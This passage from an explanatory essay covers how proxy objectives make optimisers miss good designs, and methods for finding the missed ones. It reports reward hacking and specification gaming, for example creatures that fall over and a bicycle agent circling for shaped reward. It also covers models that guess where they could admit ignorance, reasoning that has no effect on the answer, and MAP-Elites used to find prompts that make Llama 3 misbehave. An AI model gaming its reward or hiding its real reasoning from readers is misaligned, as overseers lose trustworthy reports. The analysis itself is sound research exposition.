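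An omitted quality can improve if a measured one depends on it. In the example with nine shared units, suppose the second quality can never exceed the third, as a restaurant can't serve more meals at once than it has plates. The best design by the proxy now gives the three qualities 4.5, 2.25 and 2.25 units, so the third receives units even though the proxy ignores it. The true outcome is about 22.8, compared with the best possible 27.

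Minimum standards also help, and their level matters as much as the choice of proxy. If a safety rule keeps the third quality at 2 or more, the proxy's best design is 3.5, 3.5 and 2, with a true outcome of 24.5. A minimum of 1 gives an outcome of 16, and the outcome is worse than the 7 that the search started with only if the minimum is below about 0.38.

The theorem also assumes that the optimiser finishes. A search with a small budget might stop at 3, 3 and 3 and return the best design. Up to now, a larger budget has mostly helped the optimiser reach more good designs, but here it makes the result worse. The proxy rises smoothly through that point, so the designer can't tell when to stop without measuring the true outcome at least occasionally.

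The qualities of a real design nearly always compete for some limited resource, such as money, weight, time or a developer's attention. But the competition may be too slight to matter, so whether a proxy drives out a particular quality depends on the case.

### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. One of the best known comes from Karl Sims, who in the 1990s evolved the bodies of simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. Sims wanted creatures that could travel across the ground, so he scored each one on its average speed over a life of ten simulated seconds.

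He hoped the creatures would develop limbs or snake-like movements, but they became tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some somersaulted to keep going.

The short trial mattered because a tower can fall only once, while a walker covers more distance the longer the trial lasts. If a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that averages 0.5 metres a second, which beats a clumsy walker that manages 0.2 metres a second. Over 100 seconds, the same fall averages only 0.05 metres a second, so the walker wins.

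Sims gave each creature time to settle on the ground before its movement began to count. His system then produced creatures that walked, so walking was in the search space and the optimiser could find it. It is unclear from the story whether the best walkers would have outscored the towers under the original rule. If they would have, the score was deceptive, like the distance score for two-legged robots that fell forwards; otherwise, it ranked walking too low.

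Changing a proxy to rule out one unwanted solution may only lead the optimiser to another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. This time, a creature evolved with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and swung the foot into the air as it fell, which scored nearly ten times higher without being a jump.

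Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed the safe objects every generation so that networks couldn't evolve with the answer built in. But food and poison always alternated, and the best networks did the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward. These networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. A network that learns makes mistakes at the start, and alternating avoided most of them. Putting the objects in random order removed the shortcut.

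Some solutions were lost because experts hadn't thought to write down certain rules. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as two earlier families of designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A search for underground rock layouts found one that matched the seismic data very well, but a specialist said that nobody with any experience of such data could accept it. In both cases, the lost solutions were the ones that a specialist would consider realistic.

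The collection can't show how often proxies exclude good designs, because its organisers asked for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions. A search that returned an ordinary walk and missed a much better one would not have surprised anybody, so nobody would have submitted it.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Users often want a language model to admit when it doesn't know something. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage this. The researchers asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

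Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365.

Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. On a test that counts only correct answers, the second model scores higher, by 640 to 600, although it also gave 360 wrong answers.

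A penalty for wrong answers can change this. If each wrong answer costs $c$ points, the average score for guessing is

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if $p > c/(1+c)$. To make declining the best choice below a confidence of $t$, the test therefore has to set $c/(1+c) = t$, which gives

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the model that declined still scores 600 points, and the one that guessed falls to 280.

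Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but might still rank that response below an answer rated fair that contained false statements. Right-or-wrong grading also fails to reward answers that leave out doubtful details or ask the user to clarify the question.

Benchmarks can shape models even if developers don't train on them, because developers tend to keep the versions that score best. Some training rewards also treat declining to answer the same as answering wrongly. In the simplest version of RLVR, both earn 0. If one of 16 sampled answers is a lucky correct guess, GRPO makes every "I don't know" in the group less likely.

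In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that treats the two differently. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, where they work, reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings.

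The firm's main score for the test is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The published figures are enough to calculate how three of the models would score with other penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
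| 0 | Any | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Opus 5.5 wins without a penalty, Carbon wins with a penalty of 1 or 3, and Argon wins with a penalty of 9. The answers are the same in every row, so the grading rule alone decides which model comes first. (A model that knew about a large penalty might decline more often, which the calculation ignores.)

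The wide range of hallucination rates also weakens the strongest version of Kalai and colleagues' argument. These models compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet Argon rarely guesses and Opus 5.5 often does. Right-or-wrong grading gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but it doesn't force them to. At least one prominent ranking now gives some credit for not guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on this test at 10% of its overall index and avoiding hallucinations at 5%.

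A penalty also can't help much if a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. A model that is 95% confident in a false date will still give that date when the confidence threshold for answering is 90%.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers would like to read it to check how a model reached its answer. But RLVR usually rewards only the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR also produces reasoning that a reader can rely on.

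One of their measures is causal importance. They cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer early. If $p_k$ is the probability that it gives its final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero if two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that would have given the same answer without reasoning scores close to zero, however sensible its reasoning looks.

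The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to follow. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning passed if the second model gave the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass without including every step.

Training Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle improved accuracy overall, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to reason. In a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. In geometry, by contrast, it learned to write out the calculations.

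Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of the other tasks without reasoning, so they also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering worked about as well as reasoning, or better.

These results look more like a tie than like the nine-unit example. The reward doesn't penalise useful reasoning, so nothing drives its usefulness down to a minimum, and usefulness declined on only about half of the tasks. Tasks where the reasoning was useful before training also tended to be those where it was useful afterwards (the correlation was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency). When Yu and colleagues added rewards for both qualities, both improved without loss of accuracy, which suggests that they hardly compete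 with accuracy.

Whether anything is lost depends on how the reasoning is used. Someone who wants only the answer to a puzzle doesn't need the reasoning. The loss matters more to someone who reads it for signs that a model is cheating or has misunderstood the task, because the text may have had no effect on the answer.

### Near misses that lead nowhere

Sometimes the true outcome is easy to check but progress towards it is hard to measure. *SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a researcher worked with two AI agents to design new algorithms. One of the problems they worked on, Market Split, is to set each variable in a system of equations with whole-number coefficients to 0 or 1 so that every equation holds exactly. Checking a solution is quick, but a search can run for hours without finding one.

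The algorithm can search the same possibilities using different lattice bases, which work like different sets of coordinates. In a test with 90 variables and a known solution, reaching the solution took about 4,000 times as much work with the median basis as with the best one. On a new problem, the algorithm has to choose a basis without knowing the solution.

One of the agents used a simple proxy, giving more search time to the bases whose candidates had come closest to satisfying the equations. One basis received more than five million checks under this rule and produced no solution. The rule effectively excluded searches on bases with worse near misses, which got too little time for the agent to learn whether they could produce a solution.

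A selection that narrowly misses the target can still be many changes away from the solution, as a smaller problem shows. Suppose the task is to choose from the numbers 10, 11 and 20 so that the total is 21. Choosing only 20 misses by 1, while choosing only 10 misses by 11. But the solution is 10 and 11, so a search that starts from 10 only has to add 11, while one that starts from 20 has to remove 20 and add both of the other numbers.

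The agent then gave every basis an equal budget and used near misses only to break ties. The new version solved three of four test problems with 90 variables, but the agent had also changed the search method, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of this change. Verma and colleagues later tested the finished algorithm with only one basis for each of its two processes. It solved an average of 128.6 of 156 problems, compared with 131.6 for the full version, but the 95% interval for the difference, −1.2 to 7.2, includes zero. Spreading the search over many bases probably helps, but this test doesn't establish it.

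The project's other problem is better evidence that a nearly perfect score can be far from a solution. The task is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. Verma and colleagues built networks around a hidden puzzle with yes-or-no variables, so they knew the best answer. On the largest network, the best set has 999 points, and the best of 15 eight-hour runs found one with 984.

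Verma and colleagues then translated the returned sets back into the puzzle. On the seven largest networks, about half of the variables they could read off were wrong, no better than random guessing. The search had reached more than 98% of the best score, but the sets it returned gave no useful information about the solution. A program that recognised the hidden puzzle solved each network in less than a tenth of a second. But the team designed these networks to be difficult, so the score may be less misleading on ordinary problems.

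### What the lost families have in common

The four main cases lost different kinds of design, and for different reasons.

| Outcome wanted | Proxy | Family lost | Why it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that travel well | Average speed over ten seconds | Walkers | Falling over scored better than early attempts to walk |
| Answers that users can trust | Number of correct answers | Answers that admit doubt | Any guess scored at least as well on average |
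| Reasoning that explains the answer | Correct final answer | Models that rely on their written reasoning | They tied with models that don't |
| An exact solution | Size of the nearest miss | Searches with poor near misses | They received too little search time |

Delayed benefit is the best supported of the common features. A score taken before the benefit appears reflects only the drawbacks of the steps towards it. Walking brings little benefit in the first few seconds, and a search for an exact solution may show no progress until it succeeds. Early versions of the T-maze agents that could learn or remember also scored worse than agents with fixed habits.

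The evidence that proxies discourage restraint is weaker. Right-or-wrong grading clearly works against a model that declines to answer, and the same calculation applies to any test that gives no credit for declining. But some proxies favour doing nothing. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that evolved repairs for faulty software. One repair made a sorting program always return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order. When the score limited processor time, some programs slept forever. A score that counts only what a design achieves works against restraint, but one that counts only costs or mistakes can reward restraint too easily.

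Qualities that only a person can judge also seem likely to disappear, as in the lens and rock layout examples. The reasoning experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because programs could measure both of the missing qualities and the reward just didn't include them. Even a lens's thickness is easy to measure once someone thinks of it. In these cases, the difficulty was mostly in knowing what to include.

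In all of these cases, people could already recognise the missing family of solutions. Sims knew what walking looked like, and everyone knows what "I don't know" means. A search could also miss a family that nobody has thought of, and no list like this would include it.

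## How to find out which solutions a search has missed

A search's output contains only designs that scored well and that the optimiser could reach. If 100 runs never return a design, the chance that any one run returns it is probably below 3%. But the runs look the same whether the design is impossible, bad or excluded by the objective. A log of every design the search visited adds little. In the row of ten designs, the log would contain design 4 and its proxy score of 2, but not its true outcome.

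The designer therefore needs information from outside the search to find out what it has missed. Sometimes this is a mathematical proof, such as the proof that no weighted sum ranks design C first. Otherwise, the designer needs something to compare the search results with, such as an existing good design.

### Planting a known solution

A designer who has a good design can test why the search doesn't return it:

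1. Write the design in the optimiser's format, compute its proxy score, and compare this with the score of what the search returned.
2. Start the search at the design or right beside it.
3. Start the search far away, and check the scores around the place where it stops.

The row of ten designs gives a different pattern for each of the four problems.

| Planted design | Its score and the search's result | Started at or beside it | Started far away | Problem |
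|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, against 3 for design 5 | From 4, moves to 5 | From 2, ends at 5 | Ranked too low |
| 9 | 5, against 5 for design 8 | From 8, stays at 8 | From 6, ends at 8 | Tie |
| 8 | 5, against 3 for design 5 | From 7, reaches 8 | From 2, stops at 5, where both neighbours score less | Valley |
| 5 | 3, against 0 for design 0 | From 4, reaches 5 | From 0, never moves, because the neighbour scores the same | Missing signal |

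Checking the neighbours of the design where the search stopped can distinguish a valley from a missing signal. If the proxy score was still rising when the search's budget ran out, the route may just be long. A search that starts far from the target reveals only the first obstacle, so a search for design 8 from design 0 would show the flat stretch but not the dip. Starting searches at several distances from the target would reveal both.

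Woolley and Stanley's attempts to recreate Picbreeder pictures were tests of this kind, though most of them began far from the target. Research on networks that must learn an exact rule provides a more complete example.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies networks that read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. It uses strings such as "aaabbb", in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. Once the first b appears, a network that has counted the a's can predict the rest of the string. Lan and colleagues built such a network by hand. It stores a count that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b, so its predictions are correct for strings of any length.

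They then trained networks of the same size and type in 3,360 configurations. The best one worked for strings with up to 72 a's, and it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right on a test with up to 1,500 a's. The perfect network was in the search space, so Lan and colleagues could compare the scores directly. The table gives the lowest loss they found in a small region around each network.

| Objective (lower is better) | Near the perfect network | Near the best trained network |
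|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Prediction error plus L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| Prediction error plus L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The two networks have almost the same prediction error. Developers add L1 and L2 penalties to discourage networks from memorising their training data. The L1 penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the sizes of all the weights, and the L2 penalty is 0.1 times the sum of their squares. But the hand-built network relies on weights of 127 and 254 to keep its memory exact, so it ranks far too low under both penalties. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the network, plus the number needed to encode the data using its predictions. A weight of 127 is large but takes fewer bits to write down than a typical trained weight, which is small but has many digits.

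Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, carried out the second step, starting the search at a perfect network. They used six tasks, including matching brackets and a tiny fragment of English. A genetic algorithm began with one copy of the perfect network among random ones and ran for up to 25,000 generations. On the task with one kind of bracket, the final network had a test loss 7.5% above the best possible with the L1 penalty, 10.7% above with L2 and 15.1% above with no penalty. These three networks all had a lower prediction error on the training data than the perfect network. With description length as the objective, the final network's test loss was 0.1% above the best possible.

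Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect network on all three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could use it, although without a penalty the test loss rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Since two very different optimisers left the perfect network, the objective's ranking of networks is a more likely cause than the optimiser.

Minimising description length did not always preserve the perfect network either. On two tasks, it led to a much smaller network with a test loss about 2% above the best possible. One of these tasks used two kinds of bracket, and Abudy and colleagues report that an earlier search with the same objective had failed to learn it from scratch. On this task, searching with this objective worked well near the solution but failed from far away, so the optimiser had trouble reaching the solution and needed improvement too.

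The result applies to the planted network, which may not be typical of its family. Another perfect network with smaller weights might do better under the penalties. Lan and colleagues think this is unlikely but can't rule it out. The method also requires a known solution to plant.

### Sweeping a range of targets

A designer who doesn't have a finished solution may still know which outcomes to ask for. They can then do a target sweep, running the same search for a series of targets and recording where it begins to fail.

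In *Automated Discovery of Metainterfaces with Tailored Friction Laws*, Fu, Kashala and colleagues (2026) tested which friction laws they could produce by changing the shape of a surface. Each surface has 64 tiny rounded bumps, and a design is a list of their heights. The team wanted the friction force $F$ to be proportional to $P^k$, where $P$ is the force pressing a flat plate against the surface, and tried values of $k$ from 0.50 to 1.50. They counted a target $k$ as attainable if the best design had an exponent within 0.1% of it and followed the power-law curve closely ($R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). Targets from 0.67 to 1.35 met both conditions.

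To find out whether the failures came from physics or from the search, Fu and colleagues compared the limits with the theory of contact, repeated each search at least 30 times and tried other optimisers.

Theory explains the lower limit. Let $u_i$ be how far the plate squashes bump $i$, counting only the $n$ bumps that it touches. In the team's model, friction is proportional to $\sum u_i$ and the pressing force to $\sum u_i^{3/2}$. If all the bumps have the same height, $F$ is therefore proportional to $P^{2/3}$. For other heights, the exponent at any given force is

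$$\frac{n\sum u_i^{3/2}}{\tfrac{3}{2}\,\sum u_i\,\sum u_i^{1/2}}$$

This is at least 2/3 for every list of heights, by Chebyshev's sum inequality. No optimiser could get below 2/3 with this kind of surface, and none of the runs did.

The upper limit is less clear. Between 2/3 and 1, all the runs gave almost perfect results. Above 1, the results were worse and varied more. Some runs came close to the target while others got stuck, which suggests the search was partly responsible. Physics also limits the fit. Under a very light force, the plate touches only the tallest bump, so the exponent there has to be 2/3 whatever the target is, and a steeper law can hold only approximately. The limit also depends on the team's standard for a good fit, since the exponent itself stayed accurate up to 1.40.

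The comparison of optimisers shows that a sweep with a single method could mislead. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, in which candidate designs move towards the best ones found so far, usually succeeded. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts worse designs, and Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores, rarely succeeded except at 0.85. Someone who had used only simulated annealing might have concluded that most of the range was physically impossible.

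The family of designs that people choose to consider can also limit which solutions they find. For friction proportional to the pressing force, an earlier method designed by hand could only produce slopes of 2.25 or more (in the team's units). The genetic algorithm found good designs with slopes as low as 1.36, partly by adding a group of tall bumps that nobody had thought of. Fu and colleagues also moulded rubber surfaces for exponents of 0.70, 0.85 and 1.20, and the measured exponents were within 8% of the designed values.

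A sweep tests only the outcome that the designer varies. If two surfaces produce the same friction but one wears out sooner, a sweep over friction will show that the target is attainable whichever surface the search finds.

### Mapping the best design in every niche

Quality diversity algorithms, which keep the best design found of each kind, can reveal designs that an ordinary search discards. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as a way to show how performance varies across a search space. The designer first chooses a performance score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each feature's range into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell. The algorithm then works as follows:

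1. Generate some random designs, measure their features and performance, and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its design.
3. Measure the copy's features and performance to find out which cell it belongs in.
4. Keep the copy if that cell is empty or its present occupant performs worse. Otherwise discard it.
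5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the ten designs in the row fall into two cells, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A complete map contains design 4, which no longer competes with design 5, and either 8 or 9. If the cells are instead even and odd numbers, the map contains both tied designs, 8 and 9, but loses design 4 again. Which designs the map reveals therefore depends on the features the designer chose.

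Mouret and Clune tested the method on soft robots made from up to 1,000 small cubes. Each cube could be muscle, soft tissue or a stiff material like bone, and a robot's score was the distance it travelled in ten seconds. Earlier searches had rarely produced robots with bone, even after the researchers tried many settings to encourage it. The new map had 128 intervals for the percentage of bone and 128 for how much of the space the robot filled, making 16,384 cells.

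They compared eight runs of MAP-Elites with seven of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that used the same number of evaluations.

| Measure | What it means | Result for MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance | The best robot found anywhere | No significant difference |
| Coverage | The share of fillable cells that a run filled | Better ($p < 0.002$) |
| Reliability | Average quality over all fillable cells, with empty ones counting as zero | Better ($p < 0.002$) |
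| Precision | Average quality over only the cells that the run filled | Worse ($p < 0.01$) |

Precision was lower because each run made about 1.4 million evaluations, or fewer than 90 per cell, whereas the ordinary search concentrated on a few cells. On another task, in which small neural networks had to recognise patterns, MAP-Elites did significantly better on all four measures over 20 runs ($p < 10^{-7}$), including the best performance found anywhere. Mouret and Clune attribute this to deception in the task, which MAP-Elites can overcome by using designs in one cell as stepping stones to another. They describe all these results as preliminary, and some of the robot runs hadn't finished.

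The robot map showed that robots with a lot of bone could move but were generally slower, so an ordinary search would not favour them. It also showed a group of fast robots only one cube thick. Mouret and Clune attributed their speed to a quirk of the simulator, so mapping a search space can reveal exploits as well as neglected designs.

A cell may be empty because no robot can have that combination of features, or because the search failed to make one. The measures in the table don't help distinguish these cases. Mouret and Clune counted a cell as fillable only if some run of some algorithm had filled it, so a cell that every algorithm missed had no effect on the scores.

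The number of cells also limits how many features a map can include. With ten intervals for each feature, two features make 100 cells and ten features make 10 billion. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) avoids this growth by dividing the feature space into a fixed number of regions, but the regions become coarser as features are added. Designs within each region still compete on the proxy, so a good design can lose to an exploit with similar features.

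The method has spread beyond robots. LORIA's *Quality Diversity Algorithms* reports that Meta used it to find prompts that would make the language model Llama 3 misbehave, and that Google used it in AlphaEvolve, a system for making mathematical discoveries.

### Exploring all near-optimal designs

Energy planners often look for the cheapest way to supply a country with power, but their models leave out matters such as whether people will accept wind turbines near their homes. A plan that costs slightly more might do better on those matters. Modelling to generate alternatives is a family of methods for finding such plans. A planner first finds the lowest possible cost, $v^*$, then searches the plans that cost at most $(1+\epsilon)v^*$ for ones that differ from one another.

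The margin $\epsilon$ sets how far below the top score a design can fall and still be included. In the row of ten designs, a margin of 20% would include designs 7, 8 and 9. Including design 4 would require a margin of 60%.

Most of these methods solve the model repeatedly, searching in a different direction each time. Variable min/max finds the largest and smallest amount of each technology that an acceptable plan can contain, and can then continue in random directions. Hop-skip-jump penalises technologies that earlier plans used. Both produce a list of plans, but the planner can't tell from the list how many different possibilities are missing.

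*ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) introduces a method that measures how much a search has left to find. It works on convex models, in which any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. The method maintains two regions. The inner region contains all mixtures of the plans found so far, so everything in it is acceptable. The outer region contains everything the method hasn't yet ruled out. The full set of acceptable plans contains the inner region and lies within the outer one.

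Suppose the only choice is how much wind power to build. The planner has found acceptable plans with 2 and 6 gigawatts (GW), and the physical limits are 0 and 10 GW.

| Step | Inner region | Outer region | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 to 6 | 0 to 10 | 4 |
| Test 10; the nearest acceptable plan has 7 | 2 to 7 | 0 to 7 | 2 |
| Test 0; the nearest acceptable plan has 1.5 | 1.5 to 7 | 1.5 to 7 | 0 |

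At each step, the method tests the point in the outer region that is furthest from the inner one. The model then finds the acceptable plan closest to that point, which expands the inner region and usually lets the method cut away part of the outer one. With several technologies, the gap is

$$d = \max_{z_O \in \mathcal{O}}\; \min_{z_I \in \mathcal{I}}\; \lVert z_O - z_I \rVert_\infty$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{I}$ are the outer and inner regions, and the double bars stand for the largest difference in any single technology. If $d$ is 0.1 GW, every acceptable plan is within 0.1 GW, for each technology, of some mixture of the plans already found.

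Turan and colleagues tested this on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, with a cost margin of 10%. They explored six technologies: solar, onshore wind, nuclear, coal with carbon capture, and gas with and without it. ORACLE reduced the gap to 1 GW in 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW in 144. None of the five other methods got below 1 GW in 200 rounds. The better ones ended at about 4.5 GW, and hop-skip-jump hardly improved.

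For each of the other methods, the team then looked for the acceptable plan that was least like anything on that method's list. For hop-skip-jump, this was a plan with a lot of wind, gas and solar power. A planner who relied on its list might have concluded that building a lot of wind power meant giving up gas and solar. For variable min/max, it was a plan with moderate amounts of solar, wind, gas and gas with carbon capture. The closest plan on that method's list had a lot of wind and no solar.

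The second omission may be less serious than it looks. Variable min/max searches for extremes, so its list will contain few moderate plans. But its inner region had almost the same volume as ORACLE's, so most of the acceptable plans were mixtures of plans it had found, and a planner could have recovered many of them by mixing. Much of the 4.5 GW gap also came from a loose outer region, which reflects a failure to rule plans out more than a failure to find them. Hop-skip-jump's inner region was tiny, so mixing its plans would not have helped much.

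ORACLE's guarantee depends on convexity, so the method does not apply directly to designs such as dams, which can't be half built, or neural networks, where the average of two good ones may be bad. The guarantee also covers only the technologies that the planner chose to explore and the costs in the model. If the model overestimates a technology's cost by enough to push plans outside the 10% margin, the method will miss those plans however small the gap becomes.

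### Comparing the output with a reference population

For some kinds of design, such as proteins, a large collection of solutions already exists that didn't come from the search. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have determined the shapes of many natural ones. Generative models learn from these structures and produce new ones for use in medicines or as industrial enzymes.

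The true outcome is whether a real chain folds into the desired shape and does its job. Testing that takes laboratory work, so designers use a proxy called designability. One program proposes several amino-acid sequences for a shape, and another predicts how each would fold. *Assessing Generative Model Coverage of Protein Structures with SHAPES* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a shape as designable if at least one of eight predictions comes within 2 ångströms of it on average (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Many researchers also require the prediction program to be confident in its answer. *Efficient protein structure generation with sparse denoising models* uses a common threshold, a confidence score above 70 out of 100.

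Designability is useful, and many designs that passed the test have worked in the laboratory. But when Lu and colleagues applied it to natural structures, 43.7% failed even with their own natural sequences, although all of these proteins fold into those shapes. This is a large planted-solution test, and it shows that the proxy ranks a large share of known good solutions too low.

A model can also pass the proxy without being able to produce every kind of structure. Two of the main building blocks of proteins are alpha helices, which are coils, and beta sheets, which are flat arrangements of strands. *Protein FID* (2025) points out that a model could score well on designability, variety and novelty without ever producing a beta sheet.

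To look for such gaps, Lu and colleagues generated up to about 65,000 structures with each of five models and compared them with natural ones. Neural networks turned each structure into a list of numbers describing its shape, and the team calculated the Fréchet distance between the generated and natural collections. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

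Suppose natural structures average 40% loops, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's structures average 30%, with a standard deviation of 4. The distance is $(40 - 30)^2 + (10 - 4)^2 = 100 + 36 = 136$. A model with the right average but the same standard deviation of 4 would still score 36, so the measure detects missing variety as well as a shifted average.

The models produced too many neat alpha helices and too few loops, the irregular stretches that connect helices and sheets. They also produced too few structures rich in beta sheets, such as the immunoglobulin folds found in antibodies, and too few from a region of mixed helices and sheets that contains many enzymes. Lu and colleagues also searched the models' output for small arrangements that hold metal atoms in natural proteins. Several of these, including some that bind copper and magnesium, were absent from the output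 of almost every model except Protpardelle, which produces more varied loops.

The designability filter could explain some of this. Lu and colleagues added noise to structures from Protpardelle, then used another model, RFdiffusion, to remove it. More of the resulting structures passed the filter, but they had fewer loops and more helices and sheets. Part of the improvement seems to have come from removing features that are hard to predict. But RFdiffusion has its own biases, so the experiment can't isolate the filter's effect.

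A better way to separate the two is to apply the filter to the natural structures. The structures that pass are those a perfect imitator of nature would have left after filtering, so the models would cover them well if the filter were the whole explanation. All five models undersampled large parts of this group, including the immunoglobulins. Something else must therefore contribute, whether the training data, the models or how people sample from them.

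Lu and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated the comparison with a second set of natural structures, so the gaps do not just reflect their choice of reference. Training data could explain the gaps, because the models learned from different collections, but the models do not simply reproduce that data. *Benchmarking Generative AI Protein Models Reveals Differences Between Structural and Sequence-based Approaches* reports that models of this type strongly favour particular amino acids, in a way that doesn't match data similar to their training examples. The distortion is also not limited to models that generate shapes. Subramanian's doctoral thesis found that ProtGPT2, a language model that generates amino-acid sequences, distorts the distribution of natural structures too.

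Most models also have a setting, often called temperature, that controls how varied their output is. Lower temperatures give more designable structures, so anyone who wants a high designability score has a reason to lower the temperature. The filter can therefore narrow the output before it rejects anything. *Protein FID* found that models with almost perfect designability produced structures that were still far from natural ones, and that changing the sampling settings brought some of them closer. But more variety does not always mean better coverage. When Lu and colleagues raised RFdiffusion's noise setting, its structures became more varied and less like natural ones.

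These comparisons show that the filter is one cause among several, but not how much it contributes. Measuring its contribution would require models with the same architecture and training data, some developed and tuned for designability and others for coverage.

A reference population also has gaps. Lu and colleagues used only structures that biologists had measured precisely, and excluded those determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that can handle flexible proteins. If a kind of protein is too flexible for the other methods, it will be missing from both the reference and the models' output, so the comparison won't reveal the gap. A comparison with natural proteins also can't identify useful shapes that evolution never produced.

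## Changing the objective to bring missing solutions within reach

A designer who knows why a search misses a good design can try changing the objective. Sims let each creature settle before measuring its movement, and the search then produced creatures that walked. But a change that fixes one of the four problems may not help with the others, and it can prevent the search from finding designs it would have found under the old objective.

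### Reward shaping

Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal, and the obvious ways of doing this can go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal with an added reward that had looked reasonable. The agent rode in a loop, collecting the added reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted extras add up to

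$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. As the run gets longer, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started.

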